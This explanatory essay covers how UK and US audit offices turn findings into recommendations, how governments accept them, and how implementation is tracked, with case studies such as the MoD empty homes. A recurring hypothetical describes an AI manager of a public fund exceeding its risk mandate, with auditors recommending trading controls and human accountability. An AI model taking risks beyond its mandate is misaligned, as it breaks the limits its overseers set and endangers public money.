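# Whether audit recommendations are carried out, and what public accounts committees add

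## How an audit finding becomes a recommendation, and who can enforce it

An audit office is an independent public body that audits a government on behalf of the legislature, such as Britain's National Audit Office (NAO) or the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). Auditors call these bodies "supreme audit institutions". Their staff check the government's accounts, examine how well officials have spent public money, and publish the results. In the British and American tradition, they have wide powers to investigate but very few to enforce changes. When they find a fault, they recommend a remedy, and somebody else decides whether to adopt it.

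### Financial audit and performance audit

A financial audit tests whether a body's accounts are accurate and whether it spent the money on what the legislature intended, and ends in an opinion on the accounts. A performance audit, which the British call a value-for-money audit, tests economy, efficiency and effectiveness, meaning whether the body paid too much, got too little for what it paid, or missed the result it was after. *The Lima Declaration* (1977), the basic text of INTOSAI, the international organisation of audit offices, gives the two kinds equal weight.

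According to the National Audit Office (NAO)'s *Who we are*, its staff audit about 400 sets of accounts a year and publish about 60 value-for-money reports. In the value-for-money reports, auditors recommend changes to how a service runs. Under the *National Audit Act 1983*, the head of the NAO, the Comptroller and Auditor General, may examine how a department used its resources but may not question the merits of its policy objectives.

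### Finding, recommendation and order

A finding is what the auditor has established. A recommendation is the action that the auditor, or a committee of legislators, asks a named body to take in response. An order would bind the body to act, with a legal consequence for refusing.

A recent British case shows that a committee can recommend a change without being able to enforce it. Under a government scheme funded through customers' bills, energy suppliers insulated the homes of low-income households. After an NAO report, the House of Commons Committee of Public Accounts concluded that bad wall insulation had left more than 30,000 homes with defects. It recommended that the energy department allow no more wall insulation under any of its retrofit schemes unless someone independent, competent and accountable checked every project. The government disagreed in HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes*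 (2026) for April. The department had more confidence in the schemes that local authorities run, and it cited audits of two of them. Those audits had found major non-compliance in 11.7% of solid wall insulation. That may seem a weak reason for refusing, but the refusal was lawful, and the procedure required the department only to explain itself.

The part of the *National Audit Act 1983* that covers value-for-money work gave the Comptroller and Auditor General the right to carry out examinations, see documents, demand explanations and report to the House of Commons, but no power to make anyone act on the report.

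One reason for not letting auditors enforce their recommendations is to keep responsibility in one place. Under INTOSAI's Lima Declaration, a government is fully and solely responsible for what it does, and it cannot excuse itself by pointing to an audit finding unless the finding was an enforceable judgment. If auditors could order a department to run a programme differently, the department could blame them for the result, and the auditors would later have to audit their own instructions. Under the declaration, the audited body should still comment on the findings by a deadline and state what it has done about them. Some audit bodies, however, sit as courts and can penalise officials.

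GAO cannot force U.S. federal agencies to carry out its recommendations, and the reason is constitutional. In 1985 Congress gave the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, the final say on the size of automatic budget cuts, which the President then had to order. The U.S. Supreme Court struck this down in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) because Congress can remove the Comptroller General, and an officer whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws. By that reasoning, Congress probably could not let GAO enforce its recommendations against federal agencies without first giving up the power to remove its head.

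### The British route

*Enhancing accountability for the use of public sector resources* (Hedger and Blick, 2008) traces the British system to 1857 and to the founding of the Committee of Public Accounts in 1861, when William Gladstone was Chancellor of the Exchequer. Congress founded GAO in 1921 as the General Accounting Office and put it outside the executive departments. It did not create a matching accounts committee, and this is still the biggest difference between the two routes.

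In Britain the Comptroller and Auditor General decides what to examine and when (National Audit Office, *The Comptroller and Auditor General's powers*, 2016), but must by law have regard to the public accounts committee's proposals. A Treasury chart, *Parliamentary scrutiny of public spending* (2015), shows the next steps. National Audit Office staff discuss the scope of the study with the department, share their emerging findings, and then try to agree the facts of the draft with the accounting officer, the senior official personally answerable to Parliament for the department's spending.

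The stated purpose of clearing drafts with the department is to agree the facts, not to negotiate the verdict. The National Audit Office (2024), refusing a freedom of information request for two such drafts, explained that agreement on the facts lets Parliament and the public argue about the issues instead of the report's accuracy. Staddon (2015), in *The Public Accounts Committee of the House of Commons*, passes on a warning from Patrick Dunleavy and colleagues that the difficult clearance process may tempt the NAO to "pull its punches". He thinks private briefings to the committee, and the committee's own blunter criticism, partly make up for this. The department has no veto. When the NAO published a report on the Ministry of Defence without the ministry's final letter of agreement, the NAO's spokesman called this unusual but not unprecedented, according to Accountancy Age's *NAO slammed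 for failing to check report with MOD*.

Once the report is published, the committee decides whether to hold a hearing on it. The witnesses are mostly senior officials. At a hearing in March 2026, for instance, the Public Accounts Committee (2026) questioned the Treasury's permanent secretary and the chief executive of the Environment Agency, with the Comptroller and Auditor General and a Treasury accounts officer also present. After a hearing, the committee publishes its own report with recommendations, and the government responds to each one in a Treasury Minute, a formal document that it lays before Parliament.

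The hearing matters to the auditor because, as Staddon points out, the government must formally respond to the committee's recommendations but not to the NAO's. An NAO recommendation can therefore go without a formal public answer unless the committee takes it up, in which case the government replies and gives a date. In the insulation case, the committee asked for an annual report to Parliament on all the retrofit schemes. The department agreed, set a target implementation date of autumn 2027, and said it would include the material in its annual report and accounts to align with the NAO's recommendation.

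That case took about six months. The NAO reported in October 2025, the committee heard evidence on 13 November and reported on 23 January 2026, and the government replied in April. Some acceptances in the reply committed the government to less than others. The committee wanted the department to find and repair the faulty homes much faster and to send an update every six months. The government marked this as agreed and promised the updates, but said it was unlikely to manage a significantly shorter timetable.

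The government usually accepts the committee's recommendations. The August volume of HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2026) reports that it had agreed to 615 of the 661 recommendations from the 2024–26 session, or 93%. The share has been at least 86% in every session since 2015–16. These figures measure what departments promised to do, and the share they finished, known as the implementation rate, is calculated separately.

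The Treasury and the NAO then track progress separately. The Treasury publishes progress reports on the recommendations the government has agreed to. HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes Progress Report* for December 2025 was the 22nd in the series, and the next, in June 2026, still included updates on two committee reports from the 2017–19 session. Each March and September, the NAO updates a tracker of everything it has recommended to each body since 2019, as it explained in another reply to a member of the public (National Audit Office, 2024).

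Other parliaments have copied the committee without always copying its tie to the auditor. In *An Analysis of the Sources of Public Accounts Committee Inquiries*, Jacobs, Jones and Smith (2010) examined 148 reports that Australia's nine public accounts committees published between July 2001 and June 2005. Only 44 reviewed or followed up an auditor-general's report. The federal committee produced 13 of those, and the committees in Western Australia and Tasmania produced none. So having a committee does not guarantee that anyone will ask about a given recommendation.

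### The American route

GAO can decide for itself to start a review. The House or the Senate can also order one, and a committee can ask for one on a subject within its remit (Congressional Research Service, 2021). Elizabeth Mixon describes the next steps from inside GAO in *Implementing GAO Recommendations and Audit Follow-up*. In most cases the agency sees the draft report and its recommendations, and can say what it will do or why it disagrees. GAO revises the draft where it thinks the agency is right and presents the agency's comments in the final report, so readers can see any dispute. About 60% of GAO's reports and other products contain recommendations, and GAO has made almost 1,300 recommendations a year on average since 2014.

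US federal agencies do not have to follow recommendations from the Government Accountability Office (GAO). In *B-207783* (1983), a GAO lawyer told a member of the public that "the law does not require agencies to comply with GAO recommendations". GAO has since repeated on its blog that it has no authority to require agencies to make changes. The law does require agencies to report on the action they have taken. Their reasons then go to Congress, which decides whether to do anything more.

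The 1983 letter also describes a stronger power, the "audit exception". Auditors could formally challenge an improper payment, and unless the agency gave a satisfactory answer, the official accountable for the payment owed the money personally. GAO seldom used the power even then. It suits unlawful payments but is of little use when officials run a lawful programme badly.

US federal agencies now have 180 days to report on a GAO recommendation, up from 60 in 1983. Under the current statute, published on the US government site govinfo, the agency must send its statement to GAO, the main oversight committee in each House, and the committees with jurisdiction over the programme. It must also send a copy to both appropriations committees with its next budget request. Any of these committees may hold a hearing on the recommendation, but they don't have to. Mixon says that if Congress cares enough,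 it can write the recommendation into law, ask for regular updates, or withhold funds.

The last of these has no real British equivalent. Staddon cites a parliamentary committee that described the Commons' power over spending as close to a "constitutional myth". A British department that ignores a recommendation can expect to explain itself in public to a committee set up for that purpose. An American agency may never face a hearing, but the committees that receive its statement include the ones that decide its budget.

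### A fund with an automated manager

Suppose a legislature owns a large investment fund run by an AI system that makes investment decisions without a person approving each one. The audit office examines the fund and reports that the system has been taking more risk than its mandate allows. The auditor cannot fine or dismiss anyone, or switch the system off. Who, if anyone, changes what they do in response?

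A response to a published finding could come from the manager itself, which might or might not alter its trading, or from its human principals, the legislators, ministers, board members and executives who set its mandate and can change or replace it. The British and American procedures are designed for people like these. They assume an official who has to sign a reply or appear before a committee, and who wants to avoid doing so again over the same fault.

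Hedger and Blick separate two stages of accountability. Calling someone to account means requiring them to explain what they did and why. Holding them to account means imposing a sanction or requiring them to put things right. For such a fund, an audit office that can only make recommendations, backed by a committee, reliably achieves the first stage. The second depends on whether someone with power over the fund chooses to use it.

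An auditor may not get even that far, because the fund could fall outside the ordinary rules. Under INTOSAI's declaration, all public financial operations should be open to audit, including those of commercial enterprises that the state controls, but national law does not always go that far. Under the *National Audit Act 1983*, the NAO can examine a public body if it received more than half its income from public funds that year, but a mature fund financed by investment returns would probably fail that test. The NAO would then need a specific statute or an agreement with a minister. In the United States, corporations that the government owns jointly with private investors are exempt from the duty to respond to GAO's recommendations.

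The bar on questioning policy could matter even more. A performance auditor can report that the manager broke its mandate. But if the mandate itself is at fault, because it sets a target return that no manager could reach without reckless risk, a British auditor can describe the consequences. The auditor may not question the objective, and changing it would be up to the people who set it.

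## Writing a recommendation and getting a commitment to it

A public body can be held to a recommendation only if an outsider could later tell whether it did what the auditor asked. That depends partly on how the auditor words the recommendation and partly on the reply, in which the body says what it will do and by when.

### What makes a recommendation checkable

A checkable recommendation states who is responsible, the action they should take, the result others should be able to observe, the deadline, and the evidence that would show completion.

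American government auditing standards cover the first three reasonably well. Under GAO's *Report Content*, part of those standards, auditors should aim a recommendation at the cause of the problem and state the action clearly. GAO considers a recommendation effective when it goes to someone with the authority to act and the action is specific, feasible, cost-effective and measurable. GAO's list does not include a date, which in the American system the agency supplies in its reply. The current edition, GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), applies to performance audits that began on or after 15 December 2025.

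IDI's *Performance Audit Handbook 2026* (2025), a manual from the INTOSAI body that helps audit offices develop their skills, says recommendations should be SMART (specific, measurable, attributable, relevant and time-bound). IDI also advises auditors to write each recommendation so that the audit office can later judge whether the audited body has implemented it. It warns against simply restating the finding as a recommendation. For example, if the finding is "monitoring is weak", the recommendation "improve monitoring" tells the audited body nothing new.

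The handbook reprints recommendations from several audit offices, and they vary a lot in how easily anyone could check whether they were carried out. Fiji's auditors recommended that a ministry "improve and strengthen" its monitoring and reporting arrangements. Nobody could prove that the ministry had failed to do this, even if it did almost nothing. British auditors recommended that the bodies then buying local health care should require every hospital trust whose emergency department received trauma patients to submit data to TARN, a national register of trauma cases. Anyone with a list of the hospitals and a list of the submissions could check whether this had happened.

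Legislative committees also write recommendations that can't be checked. According to a 2025 reply from HM Treasury, the Committee of Public Accounts told England's education department to work with local authorities and the Ministry of Justice to "better understand the reasons" why areas and schools differ in how they identify and support children with special educational needs. The government agreed and set a target date of April 2026, but it is hard to say what would count as missing that target. If the committee had asked for a published analysis of the differences between named areas, it would at least be possible to check whether the analysis had been published.

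However, IDI warns that a very detailed recommendation can take away flexibility that managers need, encroach on their responsibilities, and make the auditors look like consultants. The same concern about blurring responsibility keeps auditors from issuing orders. Auditors usually avoid the problem by specifying the result exactly and leaving the method to the audited body.

Even an experienced audit office finds it difficult to make recommendations both checkable and broad enough. In the National Audit Office's *Transparency Report 2025-26* (2026), outside reviewers of its value-for-money reports often found the recommendations practical, with specific actions, deadlines and responsible people, but suggested that some could cover a broader range of issues. The NAO also surveyed the bodies it had audited and received 39 responses about 28 reports. Suggested improvements included making recommendations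 both relevant and actionable. Auditors can probably make recommendations checkable most easily by asking for small things, so a checkable set may still miss the main problem.

### Which recommendations get implemented

In 2015 the consulting firm Deloitte used text-analysis software to study more than 40,000 recommendations that GAO made between 1983 and 2014, as two of its staff explained in Lincoln Network's *How Can Congress Improve GAO's Performance*. Agencies had implemented 81% of them, according to Government Executive's *Agencies Actually Pay Attention to Most GAO Recommendations* (2015).

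The variation around that average is more useful for drafting a recommendation. MeriTalk's *Smarter Gov Tech, Stronger MerITocracy*, an article in a government technology trade publication, reported that agencies had implemented 94% of recommendations on IT security and 87% of those on IT generally. Agencies struggled when a recommendation required several of them to coordinate, or when a report mentioned high-ranking officials or Congress. It also did not help when GAO repeated itself.

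The coordination result is plausible, since a department can promise its own action but not another department's. An auditor who needs three bodies to act would do better to write a separate recommendation for each and make one of them answerable for the joint result.

GAO presumably directs recommendations to cabinet secretaries and Congress when a problem is large or politically contested, and such problems would be hard to fix whatever the auditor wrote. The result about senior officials therefore may not count against the standards, under which auditors should address whoever has the authority to act. The high rate for IT security may also reflect more than how the recommendations were written. A security fix usually has an end state that a technician can test, as the guidance advises, but agencies also have their own reasons for wanting secure systems. An analysis of past recommendations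 cannot easily separate the effect of the wording from the difficulty of the task. A better test would compare similar problems with differently worded recommendations, ideally assigned at random.

Surveys link the adoption of recommendations more to relationships and follow-up than to drafting. For *Determinants of auditee adoption of audit recommendations*, Kwamena Aikins (2012) surveyed executives who run internal audit in local governments. They associated managers' adoption of recommendations with good relations between auditor and client, careful documentation and tracking, follow-up audits, and the auditor's diligence and professional qualifications. These are auditors' opinions about what makes auditors effective, so some self-flattery is likely.

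*Factors Influencing Public Sector Auditees on Implementing Audit Recommendations* draws on responses from 226 Malaysian officials responsible for implementing recommendations. The officials' own attitudes, the media, the audit committee and a government accountability index all influenced whether they intended to act. The results for actual implementation were somewhat different, which is a good reason not to treat an intention to act as a forecast.

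Audit offices take a similar view. EUROSAI's *Follow-up of Implementation of Audit Recommendations* (2020), a survey for the European association of audit offices, groups good practice under the quality of the report, a constructive relationship with the audited body, a follow-up system, and the involvement of parliament. Most of this is professional judgement. Jeppesen, in *Supreme Audit Institutions in High Impact Context*, notes that performance auditing as a whole rests on assertions of positive impact without much empirical evidence. There seems to be more advice about cost than measurement of it. IDI sensibly tells auditors to consider what resources a recommendation would need and whether the benefit is worth the expense, and a body that objects to a recommendation will probably raise both points anyway.

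### The reply

A body can accept a recommendation, accept it in part, or reject it. Partial acceptance usually means the body will take some of the recommended steps or pursue the aim in its own way. British departments "agree" or "disagree" with recommendations, while American agencies "concur" or "nonconcur".

In Britain, the government by convention replies to a Public Accounts Committee report in a Treasury Minute within about two months. For example, the committee reported on the asylum system on 5 June 2026, and HM Treasury published the government's reply in August.

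In the United States, the 180-day deadline is set by law. Under Title 31, section 720 of the U.S. Code, the agency's statement need only cover "action taken or planned". Congress added the words "or planned" in 2017 and lengthened the deadline from 60 days in 2019. Few agencies could have finished much in 60 days, but an agency can now meet its legal duty with a plan half a year after the report.

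The statute lets the agency decide how much to say about that plan, but the White House budget office (OMB) adds some requirements. Under a circular that replaced one from 1982, a reply agreeing with a recommendation must include the planned actions, where appropriate, and dates for achieving them (OMB, 2024). A reply that disagrees must give reasons, including the legal basis if the dispute is about law.

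For most audits, the OMB circular treats a recommendation as "resolved" once auditor and management agree on what to do or, if they disagree, once management has made its decision. A GAO recommendation is resolved when the agency sends its statement to Congress and GAO. A recommendation described as "resolved" in an American audit report may therefore not have been implemented, because an agency can resolve it by refusing it or by promising to act in several years' time.

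Some commitments go unmet for years. The US health department, HHS, counted 782 public recommendations that had been open for more than a year at the end of September 2024. GAO had issued 312 of them, the oldest in July 2002, and the department's own inspector general had issued the rest. HHS gave timelines for the recommendations it had agreed with, but some agencies described a recommendation only as "open" or "in progress", GAO found in *Audit Recommendations*, a review of what agencies told Congress alongside their fiscal 2024 budget requests.

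### Who sets the date

The audited body normally sets the target implementation date. This helps because the body knows its own systems and staff, but it also lets the body choose a date so late that it is sure to meet it.

British government departments have had trouble keeping to their target dates for carrying out recommendations. HM Treasury's *Revision of Target Dates for Implementing Public Accounts Committee Recommendations* (2020) is a letter sent that June to all accounting officers by the Treasury official responsible for the rules on accountability. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, had complained that departments were increasingly postponing their target dates without explanation. Some told the committee of the delay only in a later progress report, with a new date many months after the old one.

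The Treasury told departments to set dates that were challenging but achievable, and to be ready to justify them. A department that expects to miss a date must now write to the committee immediately, explain the delay and offer a new date. It must also write if it decides to abandon a recommendation it had accepted. The committee publishes these letters.

The rules do not stop the government from setting a late target date when it first accepts a recommendation. After a report on private renting in the 2021–22 session, the committee asked the housing department to write, alongside its Treasury Minute, about how its reforms would help renters understand and use their rights. HM Treasury recorded that the government agreed, with a target date of summer 2026. That date may well have been for the reforms themselves rather than for the letter the committee had asked for.

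The asylum reply of August 2026 has clearer examples. The committee wanted the Home Office to send four things with the reply: an account of the main risks to its reforms, a plan for improving data, a long-term accommodation strategy, and the full findings of an outside review of its commercial skills. The government agreed to all four but supplied none in the reply. It promised letters on the risks and the accommodation strategy by the end of December 2026, and an initial review for the data plan by the same month. For the commercial review, it promised "an update" by December and set a target date of December 2027 for carrying out the whole recommendation.

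The reply on hotel contracts had a different problem. The committee wanted a full review of whether suppliers' profits were reasonable, and of how the department would use its contracts to deal with excessive ones. The government agreed and marked the recommendation as implemented, saying that it had reviewed the contracts, recovered some money and would now check profit shares every year. It did not say whether the profits were reasonable. If the committee had asked for the figures, the government would have found it harder to claim that it had implemented the recommendation.

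### What a 96% acceptance rate shows

The National Audit Office (NAO) reports that government accepted or partially accepted 96% of its value-for-money recommendations in the six years to March 2025. The 96% listed among the year's highlights in the NAO's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* appears to be the same figure.

Departments could not accept so many recommendations if the NAO often got the facts wrong or proposed things nobody could do, so the high acceptance rate is an achievement. But it is weak evidence that departments carry the recommendations out.

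The figure combines full and partial acceptance, so a body that takes up only the easiest third of a recommendation counts as accepting it. Accepting is also easier than refusing, because a department that refuses has to defend its reasons in public, while one that accepts only has to name a date. As the asylum reply shows, that need not be the date the committee wanted.

The acceptance rate is also so high that acceptance does little to show which recommendations will be implemented. Suppose that bodies implement 60 of every 100 recommendations, and that all 60 are among the 96 they accepted. Learning that a body has accepted a recommendation then raises the estimated chance that it will act from 60% to only 62.5% (60 ÷ 96). A rejection would be much more informative, but bodies reject only 4 in 100 recommendations.

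Officials' opinions are a little less positive. In the NAO's surveys, 72% of senior officials in audited bodies agreed that the NAO helps bring about beneficial change. This figure reflects opinions of the office's work in general, so it can't be used as an implementation rate either.

### Consulting the body first

Acceptance is high partly because the audited body usually sees the recommendation before the public does. IDI encourages this and advises auditors to think about recommendations early, ask those involved what would improve performance, and discuss practical ways of making the changes, which it expects to lead to realistic implementation.

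There is a good case for involving the audited body in shaping recommendations. The body may know that a proposal would break a contract or duplicate work already under way. Officials who helped shape a recommendation may also feel more committed to it. Mixon adds that when GAO talks to an agency throughout an audit, the agency can fix a problem without waiting for the report.

The risk of consultation is that the auditor ends up asking for what the body already planned to do. Officials rarely object to softer wording or a later deadline, and an auditor whose acceptance rate appears in the annual report has some incentive to offer them. Staddon quotes a warning that clearance may tempt the NAO to soften its criticism. The acceptance rate cannot show whether this is happening, because it rises whether consultation makes a recommendation more practical or weaker.

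Only a comparison of drafts with final reports could show which is happening. American law requires a limited version of this. Under *31 U.S.C. § 718 Availability of Draft Reports*, GAO's final report must disclose any significant change that GAO made to a finding, conclusion or recommendation because of an agency's comments, and give the reasons. Under the same section, an agency gets more than 30 days to comment only if it makes a case for the extra time.

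Britain relies more on internal discipline. The NAO does not normally release its drafts, and its internal reviewers occasionally found that teams could have recorded their changes during clearance in more detail. Outsiders therefore have no good way to tell whether clearance made a British recommendation more practical or merely easier to accept.

On balance, auditors should consult the audited body, but give its views more weight on some points than on others. The body is the best judge of the method and a useful judge of the date. It has a stake in the end state, so the auditor should change that only in response to evidence. IDI sets a similar condition for all changes made after such discussions, requiring auditors to have good evidence for them and to document them.

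### Rewriting a recommendation on concentration risk

Suppose an automated manager chooses the investments of a £40 billion public fund. The fund's published risk policy sets a guideline that no more than 5% of its value should be at stake in any one company. The auditors find that the manager has exceeded 5% in several companies, that nothing in the trading system enforces the guideline, and that the board has received no figures on it for a year. Their first draft of the recommendation reads: "The fund should strengthen its oversight of concentration risk."

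This only turns the finding upside down. The fund could comply by adding a paragraph to a quarterly report. A better version would be:

> By 30 September 2027 the board should set a binding limit of 5% of the fund's value on total exposure to any one company and its subsidiaries, counting shares, bonds and derivatives. By the same date the chief executive should ensure that the trading system blocks any order from the automated manager that would take exposure above the limit. If price changes alone take exposure above the limit, the chief executive should tell the board within two working days and bring it back below the limit within 20 trading days. The audit office will treat this recommendation as implemented when it has seen the board's decision in the minutes, watched the system reject trial orders that would exceed the limit, and confirmed that the fund reported and corrected any excess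 on time over 60 consecutive trading days after the deadline. For this last check, it will recalculate exposures from the records of the bank that holds the fund's assets.

The owners are the board and the chief executive, because the automated manager cannot sign a reply or answer to a committee.

The definition of exposure matters as much as the limit. Suppose the fund holds £1.5 billion of one company's shares, £0.3 billion of its bonds, and derivatives that gain and lose value like another £0.5 billion of shares. The shares alone are 3.75% of the fund, but the total is £2.3 billion, or 5.75%, which is over the limit. If the recommendation had used only the word "holdings", the fund could honestly have reported 3.75%.

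The rule on price changes exists because a fund can exceed a limit without trading. If a £1.9 billion position rises by 20% while everything else stays flat, it grows to £2.28 billion in a fund now worth £40.38 billion, which takes it from 4.75% to about 5.6% of the fund. Without the rule, the fund would either break the limit through no fault of its own or have to sell in a hurry.

The 5% comes from the fund's own policy, which helps a great deal because the auditors are holding the board to a number it chose. Without that guideline, a British auditor who picked a number would have come close to setting policy. It would have been safer to recommend that the board set and publish a limit by a certain date, with its reasons. That recommendation would have been weaker, because the board might have chosen 25%.

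Now suppose that the fund's executives see the draft and ask for a 10% limit and another year. They show that selling some of the larger positions by September would depress the price and lose the fund money. The auditors could reasonably move the deadline for those positions to December 2027 and record why, but this evidence is only about timing and doesn't justify a 10% limit.

Even the improved version would let the automated manager put 5% into each of four banks that tend to rise and fall together. The fund would pass every test with a fifth of its money exposed to much the same risk. The auditors could add a limit for each industry or require the board to review the largest combined risks every quarter, though the review would be harder to check.

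The fund might then reply, "Agreed. The fund will review its approach to concentration limits by December 2028." This could count as a success in an acceptance rate like the NAO's. But the fund has not named an owner, has replaced a limit with a review, and has given itself 15 months longer than the auditors allowed. The audit office should record the reply as a partial acceptance at most, and say so publicly soon after the report is published.

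## Checking whether a recommendation has been carried out

Once a public body has accepted a recommendation and given a date for carrying it out, somebody has to find out whether it acted. An audit office can accept the body's own account, ask for documents, or audit the subject again.

### Three ways to check

Accepting a body's own account of its progress takes little enough work to do for every recommendation. The British Treasury does this for the recommendations of the Committee of Public Accounts. According to HM Treasury, it asks departments to report their progress twice a year and publishes their answers, and the committee can recall an accounting officer if it is unhappy with a department's performance. The weakness is that departments are assessing their own progress, and researchers have found gaming in progress reports. Even honest officials tend to list what they have been doing,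 which may not be what the committee asked for. A self-report does at least put a dated statement on the public record, which other people can compare with the facts.

Asking for documents takes staff time on both sides. It will expose a body that has done nothing, because that body has no minutes, contract or guidance to send, but it is much less likely to expose one that issued new guidance which nobody followed.

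An accurate document can also fail to show that a problem remains. The Ministry of Defence's *Service Family Accommodation Statistics* (2026) report that 97.5% of military family homes with a recorded condition meet the government's Decent Homes standard or a higher one. Yet according to the National Audit Office's *The repurchase of the service family accommodation estate* (2026), the ministry plans to modernise about nine in ten of its family homes by 2035, and the Commons Defence Committee reported in 2024 that two-thirds were in such poor condition that they were "essentially no longer fit for purpose". If an auditor had recommended bringing the homes up to a decent standard and asked for proof, the ministry could have sent the 97.5% figure in good faith, and the auditor might have closed the recommendation.

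Auditing again means collecting fresh evidence on whether the problem is still there. The NAO has examined the ministry's housing deal three times, in 1997, 2018 and 2026. Under the deal, the ministry sold most of its family homes and rented them back. In 2018 the NAO estimated that the ministry was up to £4.2 billion worse off (in 2016 prices) than if it had kept the homes. In 2026 it estimated that the loss had reached £14.5 billion (in 2024 prices) by the time the ministry bought most of them back, a figure the ministry could not have supplied by filling in a progress form.

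But the NAO can publish only a limited number of value-for-money reports a year, so a repeat audit usually displaces a new one. More than 20 years separated the first two housing reports. When auditors return to a subject, they also tend to ask a new question. In 2026 they mainly wanted to know whether the ministry had been right to buy the homes back. They recommended that it finalise its funding plans, set up a new housing body and publish a timeline for refurbishment. They did not set a target for the number of empty homes, although six months earlier the government had listed a 2018 committee recommendation to do so as outstanding.

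A new audit of the investment fund with an automated manager might be unusually cheap, because auditors could use the records of the bank that holds the fund's assets to check every trading day instead of a sample. But if the manager never came near its 5% limit during the test period, the records would contain no breaches whether or not the trading system could block one, so the auditors would also need the trial orders.

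### The NAO's twice-yearly tracker

For its own recommendations, the NAO asks for documents. It set out the procedure for a master's student who was researching how audit offices measure their impact. According to the National Audit Office's *Request for information about NAO Recommendations Tracker*, this happens every March and September:

1. NAO staff produce one spreadsheet for each audited body, with a row for every recommendation they have made to it since 2019. They fill in the report's title and date, the text of the recommendation, where to find it, and who is supposed to act on it.
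2. They send the spreadsheet to the body and ask about the recommendations that are still live. The body chooses its answers from a predefined list: whether it accepts the recommendation, whether it has implemented it, and when it did or expects to.
3. If the body has accepted a recommendation in full or in part, the NAO asks for basic information about what it has done or will do, and for some evidence of the work.
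4. The two sides discuss the answers, often in meetings, phone calls and emails, until they agree on what the tracker will record.
5. The NAO uses the evidence to fill in the last column, headed "NAO confirmation", and then updates the public tracker.

Predefined answers make it possible to compare hundreds of recommendations across bodies, which would be impractical if each department replied in its own words. But they leave out detail, so a project that will finish next month and one that has barely started could both truthfully count as unfinished.

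The discussion in step 4 gives the NAO a chance to challenge a vague answer before publishing it. But the two sides are trying to agree on an entry, and if they want to stay on good terms, they may settle on one that is comfortable for both. The confirmation column matters most for this reason, because it rests on the NAO's view of the evidence. Without that confirmation, a reader has only the audited body's word that it carried out the recommendation.

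The NAO asks for some evidence that the body is doing the work or has done it, but this falls well short of testing whether anything improved for the public. It also asks only about live recommendations, so if a department introduces a monthly check, sends proof, and drops the check a year later, the routine update probably won't catch it.

Between updates, the NAO often discusses its recommendations with the audited body's own audit and risk committee. This seems a sensible use of a small amount of time, since its members can question managers far more often than the auditors can.

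The NAO does not tell departments how to implement its recommendations, because it might later have to audit the result. Auditors call this the risk of self-review. Suppose the NAO had told the Ministry of Defence to let its empty homes to civilians, and the ministry had done so and lost money. The NAO would then have had to audit its own idea, and would have had an interest in concluding that the idea was good and the ministry had carried it out badly.

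This restraint can frustrate a department that wants to know in advance what will satisfy the auditors. It is also hard to apply perfectly, since telling a department that its evidence falls short comes close to telling it what to do next. But an auditor can usually name the missing result without choosing the method. If the recommendation was to cut the number of empty homes, the NAO can tell the ministry that the number has not fallen and let it decide whether to repair, sell or rent out the homes. A recommendation to "improve" something specifies no result, so the auditors have to describe what better management would look like, which is much closer to advice.

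The National Audit Office's *Recommendations tracker* covers only recommendations published since 1 April 2019, so it leaves out those in the NAO's second report on the military homes deal, published in January 2018. The public can still follow what happened to the empty homes only because the Committee of Public Accounts made its own recommendation, which put the matter into the Treasury's progress reports.

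### GAO and the Australian National Audit Office

In the United States, GAO follows up its open recommendations at least once a year. The NAO does so more often, but the difference hardly matters for a recommendation that takes four years to carry out. GAO decides for itself when to close a recommendation, and it can count one as implemented even if the agency solved the problem in a different way from the one GAO had in mind. It also labels closed recommendations according to whether the agency implemented them, so readers can distinguish finished recommendations from abandoned ones, which they couldn't do if the tracker had only one label for "closed".

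The Australian National Audit Office follows up individual recommendations and also carries out performance audits devoted to whether government agencies did what they had agreed to do in response to its own reports and to parliamentary committees. The auditors select a set of agreed recommendations and compare each agency's account of what it did with its records.

An audit like this costs less than repeating the original one, because the auditors don't have to reassess whether the programme was good value. It also keeps them focused on the old recommendation, which the NAO's 2026 housing report did not do. It tests how an agency decides to close a recommendation, too. If managers closed several recommendations without seeing any evidence, they have probably closed others the same way.

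An audit office can learn something useful by checking a random sample of recommendations. Suppose a government has marked 300 recommendations as implemented, and auditors thoroughly examine 30 chosen at random and find that 6 were not implemented. Their best estimate is that 20% of the 300, or 60, were not implemented. With a sample that small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 39%, but even the low end would mean that more than 20 recommendations were wrongly marked.

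That calculation works only if the selection is random. Auditors who choose the cases they already suspect will find more failures, but they can't infer anything about the other 270. Random selection also means that officials can't know which of their claims the auditors will test. The best value probably comes from checking documents for every recommendation and thoroughly auditing a few chosen at random.

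### The Ministry of Defence's empty homes

The Ministry of Defence provides subsidised homes for service families, who have to move often. In 1996 it sold about 55,000 of them to a company called Annington and rented them back, so it paid rent even on homes that stood empty.

In 2018 the Committee of Public Accounts called it "scandalous" that the ministry still had so many empty homes during a national housing shortage. It recommended that the ministry "develop a plan and timetable" for reducing the number, with a target of at most 10% empty in three years, and send details of the plan by 30 November 2018.

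This recommendation meets the standards for checkability quite well. It has an owner, a number, a date and a letter that would show whether work had started. But the committee literally asked only for a plan containing a 10% target, so a ministry that wrote the plan and then missed the target could have argued that it had complied.

The government accepted the recommendation and did not use that argument, but it set a target date of March 2022 for implementing it, beyond the three years the committee had in mind. The case then appeared in eleven of the Treasury's progress reports between March 2019 and March 2025. In the twelfth, in December 2025, HM Treasury revised the date to November 2026, four years and eight months after the original target.

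It also reported that 8,926 of 47,045 homes were empty in September 2025. HM Treasury called this about 18%, but it is 19.0%. The 18% may have come from the March 2025 figure, which was 18.4%. To meet the 10% target, the ministry could have no more than 4,704 empty homes, so it needed to reduce the number by more than 4,000 in a little over a year.

The number went up instead. These are the counts from the Ministry of Defence and HM Treasury:

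| Date | Empty homes | All homes | Share empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2011 | 6,000 | about 50,000 | about 12% |
| March 2025 | 8,800 | 47,600 | 18.4% |
| September 2025 | 8,926 | 47,045 | 19.0% |
| March 2026 | 9,400 | 47,700 | 19.7% |

The September total is lower than the totals before and after it, so the ministry may have counted slightly differently that time, but the direction is still clear. In March 2026, eight months before the revised date, the ministry had about 4,600 more empty homes than a 10% limit would allow.

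HM Treasury's next progress report, in June 2026, again covered the 2017–19 session, so the recommendation may still have been open then. The November date has now passed, but the ministry's annual statistics will not show the outcome until it publishes the count for 31 March 2027.

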